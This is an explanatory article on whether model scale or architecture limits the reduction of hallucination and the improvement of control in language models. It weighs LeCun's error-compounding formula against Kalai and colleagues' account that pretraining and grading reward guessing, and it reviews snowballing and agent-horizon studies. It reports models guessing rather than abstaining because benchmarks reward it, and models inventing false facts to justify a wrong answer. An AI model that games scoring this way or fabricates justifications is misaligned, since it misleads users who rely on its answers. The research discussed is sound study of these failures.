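# Scale or architecture as the bottleneck for reducing hallucination and improving control in language models

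## What do scale, architecture, hallucination and control mean here?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on top of these models, and the assistants have had two faults since their first release. They state falsehoods as fluently as truths, which researchers call hallucination, and they do not always do what a user tells them, which is a failure of control. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame the way developers build and train the models. Others think the models are still too small or have had too little training, and others blame the tests developers use to judge them. People often reduce the debate to "scale or architecture?", but each of those words covers several things that can vary separately, as do "hallucination" and "control".

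Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe a typical hallucination in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025 they asked three assistants, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for context or abstained (declined to answer or wrote "I don't know").

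### How a language model produces text

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token on the list as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". If a model has read "The capital of France" and gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and then "Paris" a probability of 0.8, it gives the continuation "is Paris" a probability of 0.72. This factorisation holds for any probability distribution over texts, so it does not by itself force a model to make errors.

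Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run a very large body of text through a model and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The training objective, the quantity that training minimises, is here the cross-entropy. This is the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A token adds 0.69 to the total if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, 4.6 if the probability was 0.01, and nothing if the model predicted it with certainty. A false sentence in the training data counts exactly as much as a true one, because the cross-entropy measures only how well the model predicts the text. In a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun pointed out that the probabilities must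 sum to one, so raising the probability of the right token automatically lowers those of the wrong ones. He added that it is not obvious why this works at all, because training acts on single tokens and only indirectly on whole sequences.

Pretraining produces a base model, which completes documents. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes the usual methods, in which experts write example answers for further training, or people rate the model's outputs and training then favours the kind they rated highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback). An automatic check can replace the human rating when the output is a computer program or a mathematical proof.

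A trained model outputs probabilities for the next token, and a separate procedure called sampling picks one. Sampling can take the most probable token every time or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often random draws pick less probable tokens. The procedure adds the chosen token to the text, the model processes the longer text, and the cycle repeats. A model that generates text this way is autoregressive. The basic procedure never deletes a token, though later text can include a retraction of an earlier claim.

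### What "architecture" covers

Critics of "the architecture" may mean the order in which a model produces text, its training objective, or its neural network. Developers can change any one of these without changing the others.

Nearly all current language models use a network called the transformer, whose central operation, self-attention, compares the parts of the input with one another. This gives it an advantage over the trigram model, an older design common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts the next word from only the last two. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The last two words are the same in both, so the model cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and across the two openings it must be wrong at least half the time. The trigram model writes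 in the same order as a transformer-based assistant, so the error comes from the two-word limit in its architecture rather than from the order of writing.

Transformers can be trained with objectives other than next-token prediction. Google's BERT, for example, is a transformer trained to restore the original text from a corrupted version. Transformers also don't have to write from left to right. They can be used in diffusion language models, which start from masked or noisy text and fill in many positions over repeated steps.

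LeCun's own alternative doesn't fit neatly into these distinctions. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he sketched a system that searches for a good answer in an abstract internal representation and only then turns it into words. He accepted an autoregressive decoder, "which can be very simple", for that last stage. His objection is therefore narrower than the phrase "token by token" suggests, because his system could still write left to right once it had found an answer.

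### What "scale" covers

Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the computation used in training, or the computation used to answer a question. Training computation grows roughly with the product of parameters and data, so these three usually rise together, but they have different effects. For example, if no training text mentions a person's birthday, adding more text might supply it, but adding parameters cannot.

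The Decoder, a technology news site, reports LeCun's estimate that a large model trains on roughly 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. He estimates that a four-year-old child has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes. He objects to the kind of data used, so an experiment that only adds text would not test that objection.

Computation at answering time is the hardest of the four to keep apart from architecture. A plain autoregressive model uses the same amount of computation for each token, roughly proportional to the size of its network, however hard the question is. Developers can raise the total by having the model write out long intermediate reasoning, or by having it generate many candidate answers and then pick one. LeCun calls the second method a primitive form of search and says that systems which use it are "no longer pure LLMs". An engineer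 who runs the same network ten times and keeps the best answer would probably call that scaling. A gain from such a method can therefore be attributed to either scale or architecture, so one has to specify whether the network's weights, the number of runs, or the procedure for choosing between them changed.

### Hallucination, and three ways to count it

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that the model presents as fact. Some hallucinations contradict the prompt. If a user supplies a contract with a notice period of 30 days and the model's summary gives 60, anyone with the contract can find the mistake. Other hallucinations contradict facts about the world, as the three answers about PGGB did, and finding them requires an outside source. The two kinds may also need different remedies, since a model may get a birthday wrong because its training data lacked it, whereas the notice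 period was in the prompt. With web search, an error about the world may become an error of the first kind, because the search results it contradicts are now in the prompt.

A model's hallucination rate depends on the denominator. For example, two imaginary models are each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 40 wrong and abstains on 10. Model B gets 40 right and 15 wrong and abstains on 45. The table also includes two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, which Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The three rates are calculated by dividing the counts.

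| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answered questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 44% | 80% |
| B | 40% | 15% | 45% | 15% | 27% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21% | 57% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 77% | 79% | 97% |

B beats A on every measure, but the margin is 25 percentage points for errors as a share of all questions, 17 points as a share of answered questions, and 55 points as a share of questions not answered correctly. The real pair shows the same pattern more starkly. GPT-5-mini is wrong on about a quarter as many questions as o4-mini, but when it does answer, it is still wrong more often than right. The share of all questions measures how often a user's question will get a false answer, and the share of answered questions measures how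 far the user can trust an answer. The share of questions not answered correctly measures how often a model guesses instead of abstaining when it fails to produce the right answer.

This matters for any claim about scale. Suppose a larger version of A gets 70 questions right and 24 wrong and abstains on 6. Its hallucination rate has fallen from 40% to 24% of all questions, and from 44% to 26% of answered ones. But wrong answers still make up 80% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The larger model gets more facts right but guesses just as readily when it doesn't know the answer. Scale therefore appears to reduce hallucination by the first two measures but not by the third.

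A scores 50 and B scores 40 on accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right. If each wrong answer subtracts a point, B leads by 25 points to 10.

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often those answers are right. Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that it does not measure how often a model hallucinates. A model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated but hallucinates every time. A model that is always right but always reports 0% confidence never hallucinates, yet has the worst possible calibration.

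### Control, in three measurable senses

Control, or controllability, is how reliably an output meets a stated requirement. The strictest requirements are hard constraints, which a simple program can check, such as that the output must be valid code in a given format or contain no commas. Developers can enforce a hard constraint during sampling by excluding every token that would violate it, so the output conforms regardless of the model's probabilities.

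Following instructions is broader, because the model has to work out from ordinary language what the user wants and then do it unaided. Tests of it still often use checkable requests. IFEval, a widely used one, includes a request for a summary of more than 300 words with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. "No commas" is a hard constraint if the sampler enforces it, in which case passing the test shows little about the model, and an instruction if the model has to comply by itself.

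In the remaining sense, control means that a model adjusts how often it abstains to the stated stakes. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which each test question includes its scoring rule. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention some credit t between them. A model with probability p of being right then does best to answer when p is greater than t. The same rule can be written as a penalty L for errors instead of a credit for abstaining, with L = t/(1 − t), so credits of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. As t rises, a controllable model abstains more, and it does so on the questions where p is below t.

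An instruction of this kind can greatly change how often a model abstains. On the ordinary SimpleQA questions, GPT-5-mini abstained 63.2% of the time. When the prompt stated that abstaining would earn nothing, abstentions fell to 1.5% and wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7% of all questions, although the model's parameters, its training and the order in which it generated text had not changed. The four larger models in the same study abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not nearly enough. Under penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

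Hallucination and control overlap only in abstention, when a model declines to answer. Otherwise, a model can succeed at one and fail at the other. It might follow every formatting rule when summarizing a contract but misstate what the contract says, or give a true answer in the wrong format.

LeCun uses "control" in a sense closest to the hard constraint, but applies it to actions as well as words. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 lecture he called current language models "intrinsically unsafe" and proposed systems with "guardrail objectives" that by construction would not knowingly produce dangerous actions. He argued that almost no current system can predict the outcome of its own actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Because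 a guardrail of this kind would rule out only the actions the system predicts to be dangerous, it can be no better than those predictions.

### Four explanations and who holds them

Four explanations of hallucination recur in the dispute:

- LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, blames token-by-token generation, because each new token carries some risk of taking the text outside the set of reasonable answers.
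- Kalai and colleagues, a group from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, argue that fitting a model to the distribution of text creates a statistical pressure towards falsehood, even when the text contains no errors.
- Others blame insufficient scale and expect hallucination to shrink as parameters, data and computation grow, an extension of the general case for scale that the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind has made against LeCun.
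- Kalai and colleagues also blame grading that rewards guessing, since most tests give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer and developers select their models by those tests.

In Kalai and colleagues' account, pretraining produces hallucinations and grading makes them persist through post-training. Neither explanation depends on the order in which a model generates text.

Brown's position needs more careful reading because his reported claim is about capability in general. He debated LeCun, who was then still at Meta, at a Pioneer Works *Scientific Controversies* event hosted by the physicist Janna Levin and announced as a conversation about whether machines can think. In The Decoder's account, Brown compared next-token prediction to biological evolution, where a simple rule at massive scale gives rise to complexity. He pointed to models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems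 absent from their training data, saw no sign of saturation, and expected models to keep improving with more data and computing power. In that account, he does not claim that scale will cure hallucination or improve control. The Olympiad evidence does not imply this either, because a model can reach a proof by reasoning but cannot work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, in the same way.

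LeCun's argument in the debate was hardly more relevant. He said that predicting discrete tokens fails for video and the physical world, but granted that it works for language, where the vocabulary is finite. One could accept all of that and still expect text models to become truthful. He makes a different argument about hallucination, which has appeared in his lecture slides since at least a Harvard talk in March 2024 (LeCun, 2024). In his slides for a New York University seminar the following year, LeCun (2025) wrote that autoregressive models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." and that "They are not controllable". He bases both claims on a single formula for how errors accumulate with length. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, quotes him as calling the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)."

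## Do errors compound because text is written one token at a time?

LeCun's case against token-by-token generation fits on one slide. Picture every possible answer to a question as a tree that branches at each token, with the correct answers in a small part of it. In his Harvard lecture of March 2024, LeCun wrote e for the probability that any one token takes the text out of that part. An answer of n tokens is correct only if the model stays inside n times in a row, so

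P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance that each token introduces an error, is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time. LeCun gave no measured value for e, and his slide's only reference is to a 2023 paper by Dziri, Choi and colleagues, so the argument depends almost entirely on how the chance of a correct answer falls with length.

| Error rate per token (e) | Length at which success is 50% | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
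|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 tokens | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 693 tokens | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 tokens | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Read diagonally, the table shows that a tenfold cut in e allows an answer ten times as long with the same chance of success. LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller, but he wrote in a series of Twitter posts, copied on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". That is true, but it is equally true of anyone who sometimes makes mistakes, and nobody needs an infinitely long answer. For a 1,000-token answer to be correct 99% of the time, e would have to be about 0.001%, or one token in 100,000. The formula doesn't rule that out, so a supporter of scale can accept the formula and treat that error rate as a target.

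### What the formula assumes

Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is sound, but it assumes that errors occur at the same rate at every position, that they are independent of one another, and that the model never recovers from one.

A constant error rate per token describes prose poorly. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867", a model is very unlikely to get "was" or "in" wrong, and nearly all the risk is in the city and the year. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 20 such places, each with a 1% chance of error, and no risk elsewhere. The whole answer would be correct 82% of the time. Adding another 1,000 tokens of connecting words wouldn't change that figure, because the exponent should be the number of risky places rather than the number of tokens.

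LeCun has himself qualified the assumption that errors are independent. By September 2025 he had added the words "assuming independence of errors" to his slide, and according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, he had already called it a strong assumption in his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. Strictly, the formula doesn't need independence if e is defined as the chance of a first error given that there has been none so far. But the assumption matters when e is estimated by counting all the wrong tokens in a set of answers. Suppose 1,000-token answers contain one wrong token each on average. If the errors are independent, 37% of the answers have none. If they come in clumps of ten, about 90% have none, because only about one answer in ten has a clump. Snowballing, where one error leads to others, is often cited in support of LeCun's formula, but it violates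 the independence assumption, and for a given total number of errors it leaves more answers free of error.

### What changes if a model can recover

The assumption that matters most is that one wrong token spoils the answer for good. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track, and some probability r of returning to the track at each token. The share of answers that are off track after n tokens is then

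e/(e + r) × [1 − (1 − e − r)ⁿ]

If e is again 0.1% and r is 2%, a detour lasts 50 tokens on average. The share off track climbs to 4.7% by token 200 and levels off at 4.8%, however long the text becomes. With r = 0, the expression reduces to LeCun's curve. Recovery keeps the share low only if it is frequent relative to error. If r is only 0.1%, the same as e, the long-run share off track is 50%.

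In the example with r = 2%, the chance that a 1,000-token text has never been off track is still 37%, while the chance that it is on track at the end is 95%. Which probability matters depends on how the text is used. If a model writes out its reasoning and the user reads only the final answer, being right at the end is enough. One invalid step makes a formal proof fail, so the whole text must be right unless the writer goes back and repairs it. A biography falls between these two cases. A false birthplace remains in the text even if every later sentence is true, but the later sentences are still useful.

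Models sometimes recover from errors. Sawtell-Rickson gave Meta's Llama 3 the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple", and it continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook. It did not do so every time, and in some runs it made Zuckerberg the head of another company. An informal trial with a single prompt is not enough to estimate r, but it is enough to show that r is not zero. Recovery also happens on a larger scale in written-out reasoning, where a model can make a mistake in a calculation, notice it, and still reach the right result. Its chance of ending up right falls with the mistake and rises with the correction, whereas (1 − e)ⁿ can only fall as n grows.

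An outside checker makes recovery far more reliable. Miranda's example is Lean, a program that accepts or rejects each step of a mathematical proof. Suppose a model writes a proof in ten steps of 100 tokens each, with e at 0.1%. Each step is valid 90% of the time, and all ten are valid 37% of the time. If Lean rejects every bad step and the model may try each step up to five times, the whole proof succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, using about 10% more tokens, even though the model still writes from left to right. Miranda concludes that the experiment should compare autoregressive models with and without a checker, rather than autoregressive models with some other kind. He has proposed the experiment but reported no results.

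No such checker exists for most factual claims, and LeCun's recent statements come closer to this point. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides for his April lecture at Brown, focuses on his complaint that current systems cannot predict the effects of their actions. In an interview covered in 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, he said that hallucination cannot be eradicated, because a model that predicts a likely next word has no built-in way to check its output against the facts. This is a better argument than the formula, but a different one, since it applies equally to a one-word answer, where errors have had no time to accumulate. It also leaves open whether something outside the model, such as a search engine, could do the checking.

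LeCun has also softened the slide's claim about toxic output. He told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

LeCun's own alternative also proceeds step by step. It plans with a world model, a network that predicts the state of the world after an action, which his Brown slides describe as "applied auto-regressively in representation space". Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so Sawtell-Rickson objects that errors will accumulate there too. LeCun's design partly addresses this by planning at several levels, with the higher levels predicting further ahead in less detail. Five coarse steps with a 1% risk each all succeed 95% of the time, whereas a thousand fine steps at the same risk almost never do. Errors still compound, but over fewer steps,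 and a language model can use the same method by writing an outline and then filling in short sections.

### Why improbable text need not be false

There is a more careful version of the argument that does not need a fixed error rate. Let p be the distribution of human text and q the distribution of the model's text. The gap between them, averaged over what the model writes, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

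D = average of log(q/p) per token

Because the logarithms add up along a text, a typical text of n tokens from the model is about exp(nD) times less probable under the human distribution than under the model's own. If D is 0.01 and n is 1,000, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000. The factor grows exponentially with length whenever the two distributions differ, and training never removes every difference.

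This does not show that long texts must be false, because p measures how likely people are to write something, not whether it is true. Suppose people choose "big" and "large" equally often in some context, and the model always writes "large". Each use doubles the ratio of the text's probability under the model to its probability under the human distribution. After 20 uses the ratio is about a million, but every statement in the text may still be true. A popular misconception, by contrast, is false but quite probable under the human distribution.

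Errors may still compound because a model learns from text that people wrote, but then has to continue text that it wrote itself. If its own text drifts away from anything in the training data, its error rate may rise, because it has seen few examples of how to continue from there. How serious this is should vary by subject. The internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct sentences, so models have had plenty of practice continuing correctly after one. Published proofs and scientific papers rarely include the author's mistakes and how the author recovered from them, so models have had less practice there. Researchers can measure whether errors in a model's own text raise its later error rate.

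### Snowballing within a single answer

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first studies of compounding errors. It asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. The models usually answered first and explained afterwards, and when the answer was wrong they invented false facts to justify it. When shown those false facts separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Missing knowledge cannot explain the errors they recognised. The models had already given an answer and kept their explanations consistent with it. The obvious remedy is to have the model reason before it answers, as many assistants now do. This changes what the model writes first, but it still writes one token at a time, in the same order.

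The most detailed recent study, the single-author preprint *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), makes the much stronger claim that snowballing gets worse as models grow. Eleven open models from three families wrote long factual answers, and Chakrabarti checked each claim in them against outside sources. For each model, he then estimated the share of claims that were unsupported at the start of an answer and how much that share rose by the end. Unsupported claims can include true ones for which the checker found no evidence. Across the significant results on three benchmarks, he found that larger models started with up to 7 times fewer unsupported claims, but that the relative rise within an answer was up to 39 times greater.

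The first two columns of figures in the table are his estimates for the Qwen3 family on LongFact++, one of the three benchmarks. The other columns are calculated from them.

| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise within the answer | Unsupported at the end | Rise in percentage points | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 | 1.5 times |
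| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 | 2.1 times |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 | 2.7 times |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 | 2.7 times |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 | 2.2 times |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 | 3.1 times |

The share of unsupported claims rises more in relative terms for the largest model, but even at the end of its answers that share is far smaller than the smallest model's at the start. The rise in percentage points peaks at 4 billion parameters rather than growing steadily with model size.

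Relative rises are misleading for comparing these models, because a model that is nearly always wrong has little room to get worse. On FActScore, a benchmark of biographies, the smallest model's unsupported share started at 97.0%, so it could rise by at most 3% in relative terms. The "39 times" compares the 32-billion model, whose share rose by 230%, with the 1.7-billion model, whose share rose by 5.8%. The 1.7-billion model started at 90.1%, so its share could have risen by at most 11%. Odds (the unsupported share divided by the supported share) have no such ceiling. On LongFact++, they rise within an answer by a factor of 1.5 for the smallest model and 3.1 for the largest. The rise is still greater for the largest model on this measure, but by a factor of two rather than eleven.

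The results on the other benchmarks are less favorable to the large models. On WildHallucinations, which asks about subjects taken from real conversations with chatbots, the smallest Qwen3 model goes from 89% unsupported at the start of an answer to about 92% at the end, and the largest goes from 45% to about 85%, losing nearly all of its advantage. On FActScore, the 32-billion-parameter model ends at about 45%, somewhat worse than the 14-billion-parameter model's 36%, although the uncertainty on both is wide. Larger models therefore produce much less unsupported content at the start of an answer on every benchmark, but not necessarily at the end when the subject is obscure.

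Unsupported claims may become more common later in an answer because the later claims are harder, rather than because errors compound. People who write about a person or a place usually put the best-known facts first and the obscure ones later, and a model trained on their text will tend to do the same. Chakrabarti therefore also compared neighbouring claims, using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported ones. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if the one before it was unsupported, and in the 8-billion-parameter model it was 1.71 times as likely. This is evidence of dependence between errors, though neighbouring claims may also both be wrong because they concern the same obscure detail.

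The larger model still does better in absolute terms. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the 8-billion-parameter model, which puts the chance after an unsupported one at roughly 80% and 50%. The 8-billion-parameter model is therefore less likely to make an unsupported claim right after another one than the smallest model is right after a supported one. In Chakrabarti's counts of consecutive errors, the first error in a run was followed directly by an average of 6.0 more in the smallest model and 2.2 in the 8-billion-parameter model. His subtitle, "Hallucinations snowball faster in bigger language models", is true of the ratio between the two chances but not of the length of the run.

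His proposed mechanism compares the model with a stronger one, which he calls an oracle. For each candidate token he takes δ, the logarithm of the model's probability minus the logarithm of the oracle's. The average of δ over the model's own choices is the divergence between the two, and the mean of its square splits exactly into two parts:

mean of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

He calls the first part bias and the second risk. As models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, both parts shrank, but bias shrank faster, so risk's share of the total rose from 31% to 49%.

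On his account, risk becomes harmful when sampling picks a bad token, because all the later text has to follow from it. He found that the model's uncertainty about its next token jumps at the first false claim and falls by half within one token, while the disagreement with the oracle takes three to five tokens to fall by half. The model is soon confident again, but is continuing from a false premise. If so, it will seldom detect its own error, and r in the recovery model will be low. Consistent with this, semantic entropy, a detector that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 28–34% lower on the errors that followed than on the first one.

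To test the mechanism, Chakrabarti ran the oracle alongside each model as it wrote. Wherever the two diverged beyond a threshold, he changed the model's probabilities to reduce the variance of δ while keeping its average fixed. For example, if the model gave a wrong city a probability of 5% and the oracle gave it 0.01%, δ for that city would be 6.2, far above the usual gap, and the procedure would make the model very unlikely to choose that city. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% across six models from three families. The answers stayed within 0.5% of their usual length and had about the same number of claims.

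This is good evidence that a false claim does not make further errors inevitable, since every model still generated text one token at a time. It is weaker evidence that risk, rather than ignorance, causes the errors. The procedure checks every candidate token against the oracle and in effect rejects some of them, so the oracle's knowledge still affects the text even though the average of δ is fixed. A stronger model that had learned the obscure facts would help in the same way even if errors did not compound. The 35–74% figure is also somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of several settings tried on each model, and a developer who already had the stronger model could use that one instead.

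### When the error is already in the text

Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured compounding more cleanly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by deliberately putting errors into the context. They gave models a table of words and numbers, and at each turn asked them to look up some words and add the numbers to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure is one of execution. They then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, and found that the more errors a model saw in the replies attributed to it, the more it made. Larger models stayed correct for many more turns, but size alone did not remove this effect. Models that reasoned before each reply largely avoided it.

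Errors clearly compounded here, and more computation at answering time remedied this without a larger network or a different order of writing. The result does not carry over directly to hallucination, because a model can recompute a running total from the table but cannot recompute a birthday it doesn't know. Sinha and colleagues also used LeCun's arithmetic to reach an optimistic conclusion. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a short test, but it increases the length of task a model can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693.

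In *PHRBENCH* (2026), researchers from the National University of Singapore and other universities ran a similar test on science and programming questions. For each of 460 questions, they wrote one true and several false pieces of background, none of which gave away the answer. The false versions might contradict a scientific principle, misstate a condition of the problem or bring in an outdated theory. They sampled ten answers per prompt from each of 18 models. On average, accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower with false background than with true.

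Because the question stays the same, the obscurity of later facts cannot explain the drop. Its relation to size depends on the family:

| Model | Accuracy with true background | With false background | Loss in points | Loss as a share of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 24.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44.5% | 38.0% | 6.5 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 46.8% | 39.6% | 7.2 | 15% |
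| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 52.2% | 44.2% | 8.0 | 15% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 46.0% | 43.8% | 2.2 | 5% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 48.5% | 41.0% | 7.5 | 15% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 58.2% | 47.4% | 10.8 | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 16.9 | 27% |

In the Qwen2.5 family, the loss in points doubles with size, but only because the larger models have more correct answers to lose, and the loss as a share of accuracy barely changes. In Qwen3 that share grows, and the 32-billion-parameter model does worse than the 8-billion one when the background is false. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 18 models with true background, but with false background it fell behind the much older GPT-4o-mini, at 48.3%. GPT-5.2's answers averaged about 45 tokens, which left little room to correct errors, although Qwen3's largest model wrote about 415 tokens and still lost nearly 11 points.

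The researchers also sorted the answers by whether the model went along with the false statement, worked around it or corrected it. Larger models corrected it more often, but corrections that led to the right answer remained rare at every size. Given one case with such a recovery and one without, a simple predictor using only the prompt ranked the first as more likely to recover about 85% of the time. Recovery therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so any single value for r will be an average over very different prompts.

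These errors came from the prompt, not from the model's own earlier text. A user who writes "assume the reaction takes place at 500 degrees" usually wants the model to accept the premise, and a model trained to follow instructions has been rewarded for doing so. Part of the loss may therefore come from obedience, which is a matter of control, rather than from compounding. The experiment most closely resembles a system in which one model passes its output to another, and it suggests that using a larger model does not protect such a system against a false statement from an earlier model.

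### Half-lives of whole tasks

The formula also appears in research on AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, such as repairing a program. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks and finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, showed that METR's data fit well with a simple assumption, that an agent has the same chance of failing for every minute a person would need. Its chance of success is then (1 − e)ⁿ, where n is the number of minutes instead of tokens. On this assumption, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks will succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of under a minute.

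A good fit does not prove that the failure rate is constant. METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, and on such a curve success falls more slowly for long tasks than in Ord's constant-rate model. At ten times the length at which agents succeed half the time, a logistic curve with a slope of one would give 9% success, while Ord's model gives 0.1%. One would expect the failure rate to decline with length if agents can recover from mistakes, but also if some tasks were easier for them than others of the same length, so the shape of the curve does not show how much they recover.

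The growth of these horizons bears more directly on LeCun's argument. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 50% time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although METR later found that recent values could be up to 20% too high. In May 2026 it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers its present tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours. On Ord's model, the chance of failure per minute fell from about 18% for GPT-4 to about 0.2% for Opus 4.5. Developers used larger models, different training, longer reasoning and better tools, so the figures do not show which of these caused the improvement, but they do show that writing one token at a time does not fix e at any particular level. They show much less about hallucination, because METR scores whether the task is done, and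 an agent can make false statements along the way and still pass.

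## Does learning to imitate text force a model to invent facts?

Accumulated errors can hardly explain hallucinations that are only a few characters long. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave the five-character dates for 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

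The September 2025 preprint attributes invented facts to pretraining, which rewards a model for producing text that resembles its training text. Birthdays come up often in that text, so the model writes birthdays too, including for people whose birthdays it has never seen. The preprint formalizes this explanation as a theorem, and a revised version appears in the April 2026 *Nature* paper that also contains the SimpleQA results above.

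### Generation as a yes-or-no question

The theorem starts from a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or erroneous. A text with at least one falsehood is erroneous, and "I don't know" is valid. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors. Real training text does contain errors, but the assumption lets them show that hallucination doesn't depend on those errors.

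Now imagine a test with the question "Is it valid?". Half the items come from the training distribution, so they are all valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training, because it already gives every text a probability. It labels a text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous texts. If err is the share of the model's own outputs that are erroneous, and err_iiv is the share of test items it labels wrongly, then Kalai and colleagues proved that

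err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts and δ is a measure of miscalibration.

The proof treats the two possible mistakes separately. The first is to rate an error above the threshold. The model then writes that error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, while the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so such errors are at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test. The second is to rate valid texts too low. Suppose such texts make up 20% of the training distribution, and so 10% of the test. If δ is zero, 20% of the model's output also falls below the threshold. Valid texts can fill very little of that 20%, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

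For one person's birthday, one date is valid and 364 are wrong. A model with no information about the date gives each one a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels them all as errors. It therefore misclassifies only the valid half of the test, and err_iiv is 50%. The bound is then 100% minus 1/364, or 99.73%, which matches the model's actual error rate of 364/365 to two decimal places. A model that has learned the date labels every item correctly, and the bound drops below zero.

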